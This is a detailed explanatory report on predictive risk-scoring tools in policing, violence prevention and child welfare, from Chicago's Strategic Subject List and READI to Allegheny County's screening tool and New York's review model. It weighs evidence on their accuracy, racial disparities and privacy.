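The project most similar to the one in Los Angeles was in Johnson County, Kansas, which wanted to offer mental health care to people likely to return to jail. The county could reach 500 people in four months. About 12% of the people scored were booked into jail in the following year, and the rate was more than four times as high among those on the outreach list. But recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, so a Black person who would return to jail was much less likely to get an offer than a white person who would. Using a separate cutoff for each group made recall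 nearly equal, with no clear loss of precision.

The other three settings were housing inspections in San Jose, California; a program to keep students in school in El Salvador; and an imagined service for teachers raising money for their classrooms on the website DonorsChoose. In San Jose, the first models favored buildings in richer neighborhoods. In El Salvador, the gap was between students who were unusually old for their grade and other students. Rodolfa and colleagues found that equalizing recall changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

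These results weaken a common excuse for not fixing a gap, which is that fixing it would make a model much less accurate. Separate cutoffs might also reduce accuracy only slightly in Chicago's lead model, despite its researchers' warning, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Still, four examples don't prove that a model can always be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. In each, the agency could help only some of the people or buildings with high scores, so it could choose good candidates from just below the cutoff. The adjustment was also less reliable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of those scored in Johnson County, and the gap between the model's recall for them and for white people varied more from one period to the next.

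### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012, the Chicago Police Department began predicting who would be involved in a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The first five versions produced a score called the Strategic Subject List, or SSL. The sixth, called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, sorted people into tiers. All six estimated the risk that a person would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months.

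The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the last two versions.

| Input | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Times shot | Yes | Yes |
| Times a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Yes | Yes |
| Age at latest arrest | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for violent incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for illegal use of a weapon | Yes | Yes |
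| Trend in involvement in crime | Yes | Yes |
| Drug arrests | Yes | No |
| Gang affiliation | Yes | No |

Dropping drug arrests, which are especially uneven by race, probably made the model fairer. But arrests still determined who got a score. The model scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the past four years, even for a minor, nonviolent offense. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

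Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score. The department told the inspector general this was because it gives permanent ID numbers to people it arrests, but not to victims. The list was supposed to help find likely victims, so this was a serious gap, and checking error rates among people with scores wouldn't have revealed it.

One of the list's official uses was the Custom Notification Program, which was meant to connect people at risk with social services. The scores could also help district commanders choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution and were part of the department's strategy against gangs.

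### Whether the list prevented shootings

*Predictions put into practice* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, compared the 426 people on the 2013 version of the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The program had no detectable effect on homicides across the city.

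RAND researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings. The study wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. But if this explanation is right, the list helped produce the arrests it was supposed to predict. Later versions also used arrests for violence as an input, so an arrest that happened because of the list could raise a person's next score.

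By the time RAND published its results, the department said it was already using Version 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, nobody had evaluated Versions 2 through 5. The office also found that the department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a teenager arrested once in 2016 could have had the same score more than two years later, and someone first arrested in 2017 would have had none. A small share of the records contained errors, such as crimes dated after the supposed offender's death.

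Officers misunderstood the scores too. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. The department had identified 16.3% of the people with a score as confirmed members. The only training material for commanders described Version 3, and two commanders told the inspector general they didn't know of any formal training.

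The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, a month after the federal grant expired. It had no plan to pay for the model after that and had never received the algorithm from the university. Money and poor planning may therefore have influenced the decision as much as concerns about fairness did. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that the department should never have used the databases and that people of color were overrepresented in them. The inspector general noted that the racial makeup of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city.

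### Why being shot is a better outcome to predict than an arrest

An arrest depends on what police do as well as on what a person has done, because officers have to learn of a crime, settle on a suspect and decide to make an arrest. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chicago police made an arrest in 26% of homicides and 5% of nonfatal shootings in 2016. A model trained on these arrests would count most people who shot someone as not having done so. It would also learn from arrests of the wrong person. The Strategic Subject List counted arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person.

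Biased arrest records can understate crime in poor neighborhoods as well as exaggerate it. The Los Angeles Times describes a study of Chicago and seven other cities in which crime in poor neighborhoods didn't always lead to more arrests, which the researchers took as a sign of biased enforcement. Police can arrest people in a neighborhood too readily for minor offenses and still fail to solve the shootings there, so arrest records can exaggerate minor crime and understate gun violence.

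Records of who gets shot are much more complete. Illinois requires health care workers to report gunshot wounds to local police, and most people who are shot need medical care. An officer's opinion of a person has little effect on whether they are recorded as a victim. Some victims will still be missing, such as those who treat their own wounds or get care outside Chicago.

A model's inputs can be biased even when the outcome it predicts is recorded reliably. If a model uses past arrests to predict who will be shot, a man whom police stop often may get a higher score than a neighbor who faces the same danger. Because records of shootings are fairly complete, an auditor can find such errors by checking whether people with the same score are shot equally often, while an audit based on arrests could miss them.

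### Finding men for READI Chicago

Bhatt and colleagues ran a trial of READI Chicago, a program that used similar police records to offer people jobs. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty nonprofit, managed the program in five neighborhoods with some of the city's highest rates of gun violence. Men could work 29.5 hours a week for up to 18 months, at first on tasks such as cleaning parks or packing meals. Three mornings a week, they attended paid sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead them into trouble and practice different responses.

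The program found men in three ways. A model identified 1,232 of the 2,456 men in the trial, outreach workers recommended 878, and the other 346 were leaving jail or prison. A lottery then selected about half of each group to be offered services.

The model used more than 1,400 variables from arrest and victim records to predict whether a person would be the victim of a violent gun crime, or be arrested for one, in the next 18 months. About 91% of the events it predicted were victimizations, which reduced the effect of errors in the arrest records on the outcome. The researchers left race out of the model because it's unclear whether the law allows race to help decide who gets a service. Separate cutoffs by race, like those in the Los Angeles project, raise the same legal question.

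Even with this model, some people at risk could not be offered a place. The model scored people with at least one arrest or two reported victimizations in the past 50 months. To be referred, a man also needed an adult arrest since 2014, because the researchers could share only information that was already public. Men who had never been arrested could not be referred, even if they had been shot twice and the model had scored them.

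Outreach workers could recommend men with little or no recent police record. They were supposed to use what they heard in the neighborhood to choose the men at highest risk. They also passed over some men they thought weren't ready, such as those still intent on revenge or unwilling to come sober.

Of the men outreach workers recommended, 161 had too little recent police contact for a score, and most of the others scored below the trial's average. Yet in the control group, the men outreach workers chose were shot or killed about as often as the men the model chose. The outreach workers in Chicago seem to have known things that the police records didn't show, whereas in New York the Homebase questionnaire had predicted risk better than caseworkers did. Only 35 of the men the outreach workers recommended had already entered the trial through the model, so the two methods found mostly different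 people.

### What the trial found

All three methods found men in extreme danger. About 35% of the men had been shot before they entered the trial. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), that rate was 52 times the city average and 2.7 times the rate for other young men in the same neighborhoods.

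Before looking at the results, the researchers had chosen an index of serious violence as their main outcome. It gives equal weight to shooting and homicide victimizations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violent crimes. The program had no statistically significant effect on this index. The three parts moved in different directions:

| Within 20 months | Change among participants | Statistically significant? |
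|---|---|---|
| Shooting and homicide victimizations | 12% fewer | No |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% fewer | Not after adjusting for multiple tests |
| Arrests for other serious violent crimes | 11% more | No |

The researchers tested three outcomes, which made a striking result by chance more likely, and they adjusted for this. The 65% drop is also based on few arrests. Based on the working paper's figures, the control group had about 32 arrests for shootings and homicides, and the men offered a place had roughly 14 fewer.

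Biased policing is less of a problem for this comparison than it would be for a prediction, because the lottery should have made the two groups equally likely to face unfair arrests. The comparison could still mislead if the program made police less likely to notice participants, for example by keeping them at work during the day. But arrests for minor offenses, where officers have the most discretion, didn't clearly fall. The drop in shootings and homicides that led to arrests was also concentrated on weekends, when the men weren't at work.

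Results differed by how the men were found. The figures in this table come from the 2023 working paper by Bhatt and colleagues and differ slightly from the published ones.

| | Model | Outreach workers | Leaving jail or prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of involvement in gun crime, among men with a score | 13.7% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men in the control group | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
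| Share of men offered a place who started | 37% | 78% | 60% |
| Change in shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 participants | 4.8 more | 6.0 fewer | 3.7 fewer |
| Change in arrests for shootings and homicides per 100 participants | 0.9 fewer | 3.3 fewer | 0.7 fewer |

The clearest gains were among men recommended by outreach workers. The published version, *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), reports that their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their shooting and homicide victimizations fell by 43%. Both results remain statistically significant after the adjustment for multiple tests.

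None of the changes for men chosen by the model was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the program was ineffective for them, because few of them started it, which makes any effect hard to measure. The uncertainty range for their victimizations runs from about 6 fewer to 15 more per 100 participants. These men were also harder to find. Outreach workers reported that they could not locate 14% of the first 775 men referred.

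Outreach workers may have chosen men who were more open to change, or given more support to men they already knew. Among the men who started the program, those referred by outreach workers also averaged more paid hours, 786 compared with 659 for those chosen by the model. In an exploratory analysis, the gains among outreach referrals came almost entirely from men the model also rated as high-risk. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work better together, but only about a quarter of the outreach referrals had above-average risk scores, so a new trial would have to confirm this.

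The trial provides little evidence about racial fairness, because 97% of the men were Black. It can't show whether the model would miss a larger share of the people at risk in one racial group than in another. READI also excluded women, partly because the most common causes of deadly violence against them are different.

### The estimated savings

READI cost about $46,000 per participant, not counting the wages and stipends. The published paper estimates that it saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or $4 to $18 for every dollar spent. The savings estimate is statistically significant even though the main index isn't, because the estimate gives far more weight to shootings and homicides than to other crimes.

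Between 70% and 87% of the savings estimated in the working paper come from harm that participants would otherwise have done to others, which the researchers infer from their arrests. The higher estimate also assumes that each arrest represents several crimes that police didn't solve. At Chicago's 2016 rate, one arrest for a nonfatal shooting would represent 20 shootings, so a difference of a few arrests can change the estimate greatly. The savings could well be large, but they are much less certain than the finding that these men were in danger.

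### Who receives the list

READI and the Strategic Subject List both used Chicago police data to estimate a person's risk over 18 months, but the results went to different people. READI's results went to outreach groups, whose workers could offer a man a job but couldn't arrest him. For each man who had won the lottery, READI's researchers gave these groups a sheet with his name, age, mugshot and the locations of recent arrests, and later his recent addresses and court dates. They didn't share the names of men from the model's list who had lost the lottery.

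The police department let every officer see the Strategic Subject List scores and didn't monitor how they used them. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The county sheriff had access under a data-sharing agreement, prosecutors sometimes received scores in defendants' records, and briefings to the mayor's office sometimes included whether the people involved in a shooting had scores. Senior police staff wrongly told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access to the scores.

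The police department's offer of services came with a threat. Under its rules, a person who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The offer could therefore leave someone with a high score and no convictions worse off.

The harm that biased records can do also depends on who receives the predictions. Bhatt and colleagues accepted some influence from biased police records because they thought it would do fairly little harm when the result was an opportunity. The Chicago Police Department couldn't make that argument, since it used the same score for offers of services and for tougher prosecution.

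The Strategic Subject List also combined the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone. READI's model did much the same, but its outreach workers would offer the same job to a likely victim and a likely shooter. An officer who saw a high score on the police dashboard couldn't tell whether the person was a likely victim or a likely shooter. The inspector general recommended that any future program consider whether a score predicts that someone will be a victim, an offender or both, and that it give access to the scores only to people who need them for their work.

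## Scoring families for investigation and support in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, scores families with children for two purposes. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Hello Baby uses scores to decide how much voluntary support to offer families with newborns. The same county department runs both, whereas READI Chicago gave its list to people who could only offer jobs.

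### From a neglect report to a score

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of child abuse. County staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect, such as inadequate housing, truancy or a parent's drug use. The score affects the decision only for these reports, which made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

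Before August 2016, call screeners relied on their own judgment. They could look a family up in the county's data warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. They almost never learned what happened to the families afterward. The county hired Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and others to build a model that would summarize the records. Vaithianathan later led the development of the county's housing score.

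The model estimates how likely a court is to order a child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including parents, siblings and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover courts, jail, births, other county services and earlier reports to the child-welfare agency. The model doesn't use race as a variable.

The developers ranked children in old data by their estimated chance of being removed from home and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance would have been in the top 5% of those children. But courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score, according to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an analysis of the tool's design.

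The model scores each child, but the screener sees only one result for the household.

| Scores and ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least one score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | A high-risk label | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves dropping the report |
| No score above 12, and no child under 7 | A low-risk label | Don't investigate, though staff can do so without a supervisor's approval |
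| Anything else | The highest child's score, from 1 to 20 | None |

In an ACLU example, three siblings aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the teenager's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group. The county had a reason to consider the other children, since its staff already had to assess every child in the home, but it could still have shown screeners all three scores.

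The county's website says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm." A document from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it more precisely as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from the home. Removal is a proxy for harm, and it depends on the decisions of investigators and judges as well as what happened in the home. If they have removed some groups' children too readily, the model will learn to give those groups higher scores.

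Staff don't follow the scores blindly. For a time, a technical fault gave screeners some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. It also found that screeners' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would make earlier injustices worse.

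### Hello Baby

Hello Baby began in 2020 and is open to every family with a baby born in one of the county's birthing hospitals, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*. Families can take part until the child turns three. A model sorts them into three tiers:

- The universal tier is for all families.
- In the family support tier, staff from 28 neighborhood centers contact parents and connect them with services.
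- The priority tier, planned for about 5% of families, offers more intensive help with needs such as child care, housing, medical care and legal problems.

The model uses 59 variables. To reduce racial bias, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) left out data that cover only part of the population, such as records of services paid for by Medicaid. The department calls the remaining data universal because anyone could appear in them. But according to TalkPoverty (2019), a news site about poverty, the county's list of available sources included records of homelessness, jail, juvenile probation and child welfare, which are mostly about poor people.

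Parents who don't want a score have to opt out. Hospital staff give them a handout explaining how, and the county then sends a reminder to the address they gave the hospital. Putnam-Hornstein, who also worked on this model, told TalkPoverty that the process is "truly voluntary from start to finish." That fairly describes the services, which parents can refuse or leave at any time. It's less true of the scoring, because a mother who moves and never sees the reminder can be scored without having agreed to it.

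The county promises that Hello Baby is separate from investigations, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby* page calls the program "unaffiliated with child protective services." The promise matters because, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) acknowledges, new mothers often hesitate to ask for help if they think it could involve the child-welfare system. The department describes a mother named Destiny who was behind on her bills and turned down services at the hospital, then accepted them when someone from Hello Baby contacted her directly.

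Keeping families' trust is harder when the same department offers them help and investigates them. If being placed in the priority tier ever counted against a family in a later neglect report, accepting help would carry a risk the parents hadn't agreed to.

### The dispute over race

Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the neglect reports involve a Black child. The tool can change which reports lead to an investigation, though not who gets reported. Researchers disagree about whether it has made decisions about whom to investigate fairer.

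In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the scores. After they finished the paper, the county told them that the data contained errors, including duplicate identities for some children, and sent a corrected file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the corrected data in an *Extended Analysis* (2022). The table shows the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the scores.

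| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Workers using the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |

Relying on the tool alone would have produced a much wider gap between Black and white children than workers' decisions did. It would also have led to investigations of more children overall, 58% compared with about 47%, so the two sets of results aren't quite comparable. In the original version, the totals were closer and the pattern was much the same. The tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, compared with 62% and 53% under workers' decisions.

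In the original paper, the tool alone made the right decision more often than workers did, judged by later removals. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right slightly less often than workers, and Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't show which is more accurate.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. But the high-risk rule makes investigation the default for scores in a certain range, and in the rerun, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores in that range.

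Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after staff began using the tool, drawing on 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar allegations, families and scores, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

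The gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds of the original difference. The researchers credit the default, which leaves less room for individual judgment. They also found that the racial gap varied less from one screener to another. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced but grew again over the following years, and only the reduction among high scores clearly lasted.

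The racial gap in removals also seems to have narrowed. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because staff had to investigate all of them. They estimated that the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its original size. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually use.

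Two of the three researchers built the tool and disclose a financial interest in a data consultancy. Their method is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing else affected the treatment of Black and white families differently when the tool came into use.

A smaller racial gap in investigation rates isn't always an improvement. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group for child-welfare reform, argued in response to an earlier evaluation that Black families should be treated more like white families, "not the other way around." In the simplest before-and-after comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black families and barely changed for white families, so the overall change is the kind NCCPR argued for. But among reports with high scores, investigations increased, apparently more for white families. Whether that is good depends on whether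 those investigations protected children.

The researchers counted a child as wrongly left alone if staff didn't investigate a report and the child was removed from home within six months of it. Such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. Investigations that didn't lead to a removal also became slightly less common for both groups, although they increased among reports with high scores. Because the researchers counted every removal as the right decision, these measures can't reveal bias in removals themselves.

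The county has overstated how well the studies agree. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) compares an evaluation by Stanford researchers with early drafts of two other studies, including the Colorado trial described below, and finds "striking alignment." The Stanford evaluation estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant, and some of the data came from the pandemic. The estimates in both drafts have since changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues' draft estimated that the removal gap had shrunk by 73%, but the published paper gives 48%. The Colorado researchers have withdrawn their claim that a reduction in health disparities was statistically significant.

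### How the studies can all be right

Stapleton and colleagues compare the tool's scores with the decisions of workers who use it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the decisions of workers who use the tool with those of workers who didn't have it. The scores can therefore be more unequal than workers' decisions and still make those decisions more equal than they would be without the tool.

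Suppose 100 Black families and 100 white families are reported for neglect. The model gives a high score to 50 of the Black families and 30 of the white ones.

| Families investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (every high score) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Workers without the tool: high scores | 35 of 50 | 15 of 30 | |
| Workers without the tool: other scores | 15 of 50 | 21 of 70 | |
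| Workers without the tool: total | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Workers with the tool: high scores | 35 of 50 | 21 of 30 | |
| Workers with the tool: other scores | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 | |
| Workers with the tool: total | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Among families whose records would give them a high score, workers investigate 70% of the Black families with or without the tool. The share of white families they investigate rises from half without the tool to 70% with it. The overall racial gap in investigation rates falls from 14 percentage points to 10 when workers use the tool, even though it would have risen to 20 if they had always followed the tool.

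Workers now treat families with the same score alike, so the remaining gap exists entirely because more Black families have high scores. Whether the gap is fair depends on what the scores reflect, danger to children or earlier unequal treatment, and neither comparison can show which.

The results also depend on the period studied. Stapleton and colleagues' data begin in 2015 and show little change when the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose data begin in 2010, note that the gap was unusually small in the quarter just before the launch, so a study with little data from before the launch may find less improvement. They also count reports rather than children, and classify a report as Black if any child on it is Black.

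The ACLU studied the tool's high-risk labels instead of workers' decisions. Using the tool's formula and county data, it found that the rules would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. That difference could exist whether or not the tool improved on workers' earlier decisions. The ACLU mainly argues that some of the difference results from choices the public never debated.

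The choice to use the highest score in a household generally raises the scores that screeners see. Another choice was to use jail and mental health records, which reflect whom those systems have targeted. The model also uses facts that parents can't change, so an old problem can affect a family's score each time someone reports the family. The developers described the threshold they used to select variables as "rather arbitrary," and such a threshold can determine whether a parent's diagnosis affects the family's score.

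### Records that wealthier families don't leave

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected more broadly in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool scores poor families on data that wealthier families never produce, because many of its records come from public services.

Suppose two mothers have depression and struggle to look after their children. One sees a therapist through private insurance and hires a babysitter. The other goes to a clinic that bills Medicaid and asks the county for help. Only the second mother's treatment and request for help appear in the data warehouse. If neighbors report both mothers for neglect, the second may get a higher score because she used public services. Correcting errors in the data wouldn't solve this problem, because the records about her can be accurate.

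De-Arteaga and colleagues are also concerned that relying on the scores could disadvantage people who have asked the government for help. If parents know this, they may avoid the services that could keep their children safe.

The county defends the tool as more accurate than the decisions staff made without it. In a response to an ethics review it had commissioned, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed with the reviewers that choosing a less accurate way to judge risk would itself raise "significant ethical issues." The county also argues that the tool lets staff use a large amount of information that would take much longer to review by hand. Screeners could already see these records, so removing the score wouldn't make poor families' histories private.

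Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that low income increases maltreatment, so signs of poverty may help to identify children in danger. But a model can be accurate overall and still treat rich and poor families differently. Detailed records on poor families may improve its ranking while wealthier children in equal danger still get low scores. To check for this, researchers would need to compare families with the same score but different incomes, using an outcome that doesn't depend on the child-welfare agency, such as injuries.

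The county partly accepted the concern about uneven data when it left Medicaid-funded services out of Hello Baby. The child-welfare and jail records can still produce the imbalance Eubanks describes, though parents can refuse the support they are offered after a high Hello Baby score.

### Disability and the Justice Department

Because the tool uses health records, it may also discriminate against disabled parents. The Associated Press obtained the variables in several child-welfare models and found that they included direct or proxy measures of disability. It reported in January 2023 that Justice Department civil rights lawyers were examining the Allegheny tool after several complaints.

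One complaint came from Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who took their seven-month-old daughter to the emergency room in 2021 after she stopped eating properly and became dehydrated. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said "the machine has labeled you as high-risk" (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*).

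If Frank's account is correct, the score reached someone who wasn't supposed to see it. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that investigators and caseworkers have no access to the scores, which should affect only the decision to investigate. The public account doesn't establish that the score caused the removal, or that the parents' disabilities raised it. The ABA Journal also reports that the ACLU knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score, which makes these claims hard to test.

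Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids governments from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. Putnam-Hornstein replies that parents' mental health and drug use are relevant to a child's safety and that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of considers them. A parent's condition can be relevant in a particular case, but a diagnosis in a database may show little about how well the parent copes with the condition.

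Disability data may not be essential for predicting risk. A similar tool tested in Colorado leaves it out and relies mainly on child-welfare history, yet its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for a version of the Allegheny tool. The comparison isn't exact, because the Colorado developers had much more training data.

Frank told the ABA Journal that the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. As of December 2026, it doesn't seem to have announced any findings, a settlement or the end of the investigation, and the county still presents the tool as part of its work.

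### The randomized trial in Colorado

The Pittsburgh studies evaluate the tool mostly by the child-welfare system's later actions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) uses hospital records to test whether a similar tool makes children safer. Vaithianathan and colleagues built that tool for a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate.

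In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery determined whether a team could see the scores for each household. Workers could look up the family's history even when the score was hidden. They didn't have to use the score when it was available, but their notes record one in at least 73% of those cases. As in Pittsburgh, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, but no score made investigation the default.

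Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into one index of harm, which fell by a small but statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. They chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but decided how to combine them later, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

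Workers seem to have made better choices when the scores were available, even though they didn't investigate more families overall or more of the families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later had less hospital-recorded harm. Among the children they did visit, investigators found injuries about 5 percentage points more often than in the control group, where the rate was 6%.

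Notes from the meetings suggest a possible explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The score summarized the family's past, so workers may have had more time to consider the latest report, which the model didn't use. The benefits came mainly in complex cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

The results on disparities are weaker. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income all appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant combined result, but Grimon and Mills found that this was an error caused by how a software command handled their variables.

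The trial included only 170 Black children, too few for firm conclusions about them. Without the score, Black children with below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the score, teams investigated both groups at about the same rate. However, some of the groups being compared may have had as few as 23 children.

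The trial also provides one of the few checks on using removal from the home as a proxy for harm. In the control group, children with higher scores had more hospital visits related to maltreatment, and this held across racial, gender and income groups. The scores therefore partly reflect children's health, as well as the agency's habits. This doesn't show that the same score means the same level of danger in every group.

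Other research also suggests that workers use scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they often said it gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

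The Colorado trial therefore better supports showing workers a score than making a high score trigger an investigation. Simulations by Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the tool were better at finding children at risk and treated groups more equally than a rule based on scores alone would have. But Rittenhouse and colleagues credit Pittsburgh's default with much of the reduction in its racial gap. Rittenhouse is now studying how investigations affect children near the high-risk cutoff, which could help show whether the default protects them.

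## Selecting child-protection cases for review in New York City

Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model that predicts severe harm to children to help it choose which open investigations senior staff will check. Pittsburgh's screening tool is used earlier, when staff are deciding whether to investigate a family. The New York agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its review team can handle only 200 to 300 cases a month.

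### How the model chooses a case

The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation lists the model in its register as the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol. Ten days into an investigation, the model gives each child involved a score that estimates how likely the agency is to confirm an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of that child in the next 24 months. Each investigation gets the highest score among its children, and the team reviews the cases at the top of the list. The cutoff therefore depends on how many cases the team has time to review, not on a fixed level of risk.

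Much of what the public knows about the model comes from an internal audit that the agency released after a records request. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, the audited version used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. These included past injuries to the child, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, the family's neighborhood, and the length of calls about the child. The news and culture site Defector adds that the model considered whether a parent was abused as a child and whether a parent was "unable/unwilling" to meet the child's basic needs. The last variable doesn't distinguish a parent who can't afford food from one who withholds it.

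The agency has since retrained the model on investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022, partly because its policies and practices had changed. The new version may no longer use neighborhood or health data. It also scores families in CARES, the agency's more supportive alternative to a traditional investigation, so their cases can now be selected for review too.

### What a review can lead to

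According to the register, the review is a check on the agency's own work. If reviewers find that staff skipped a required step or left something undocumented, they contact the field office and make sure it fixes the problem. The score has no other role in decisions about services or interventions.

The Markup reports that a senior specialist reviewing a case can hold an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. Marisa Kaufman, an agency spokesperson, said these steps can include interviewing family members and other people who know the family, referring the family to services, or consulting clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers. A review could therefore protect a child whose investigator missed something, but it could also bring more questions, and perhaps a court case, to a family that would otherwise have heard less from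 the agency.

The agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case, and it doesn't show the review team the scores. Hiding the scores prevents staff from giving them too much weight. But reviewers know that their cases come from the top of a list, and an investigator who hears from them may guess that the model flagged the case.

Keeping a flag from families is harder to justify than keeping scores from investigators. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in the evidence the agency hands over suggests it uses such a tool. A lawyer who doesn't know about a flag can't ask whether an error in the records caused it. The agency could tell parents about a flag after the case closes and still keep scores from investigators.

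Outsiders have struggled to get even general information. Abdurahman (2021), in *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk*, describes a records request from December 2019 that took nine months and produced three heavily redacted documents about university contracts. The agency refused to release the algorithm, citing an exemption for records that could endanger someone's life or safety. The city's new algorithm office may eventually make more of this information public. The office was due by June 2026, but McDonough reports that by August the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

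### What the audit found

The audit concluded that the model was better than the agency's earlier criteria at predicting which past cases ended in harm. Those criteria included whether the child was under one or the caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. The model's greater accuracy is the main argument for it, because the team can review only a small share of cases whatever method it uses, and a better ranking should bring more children in danger to its attention.

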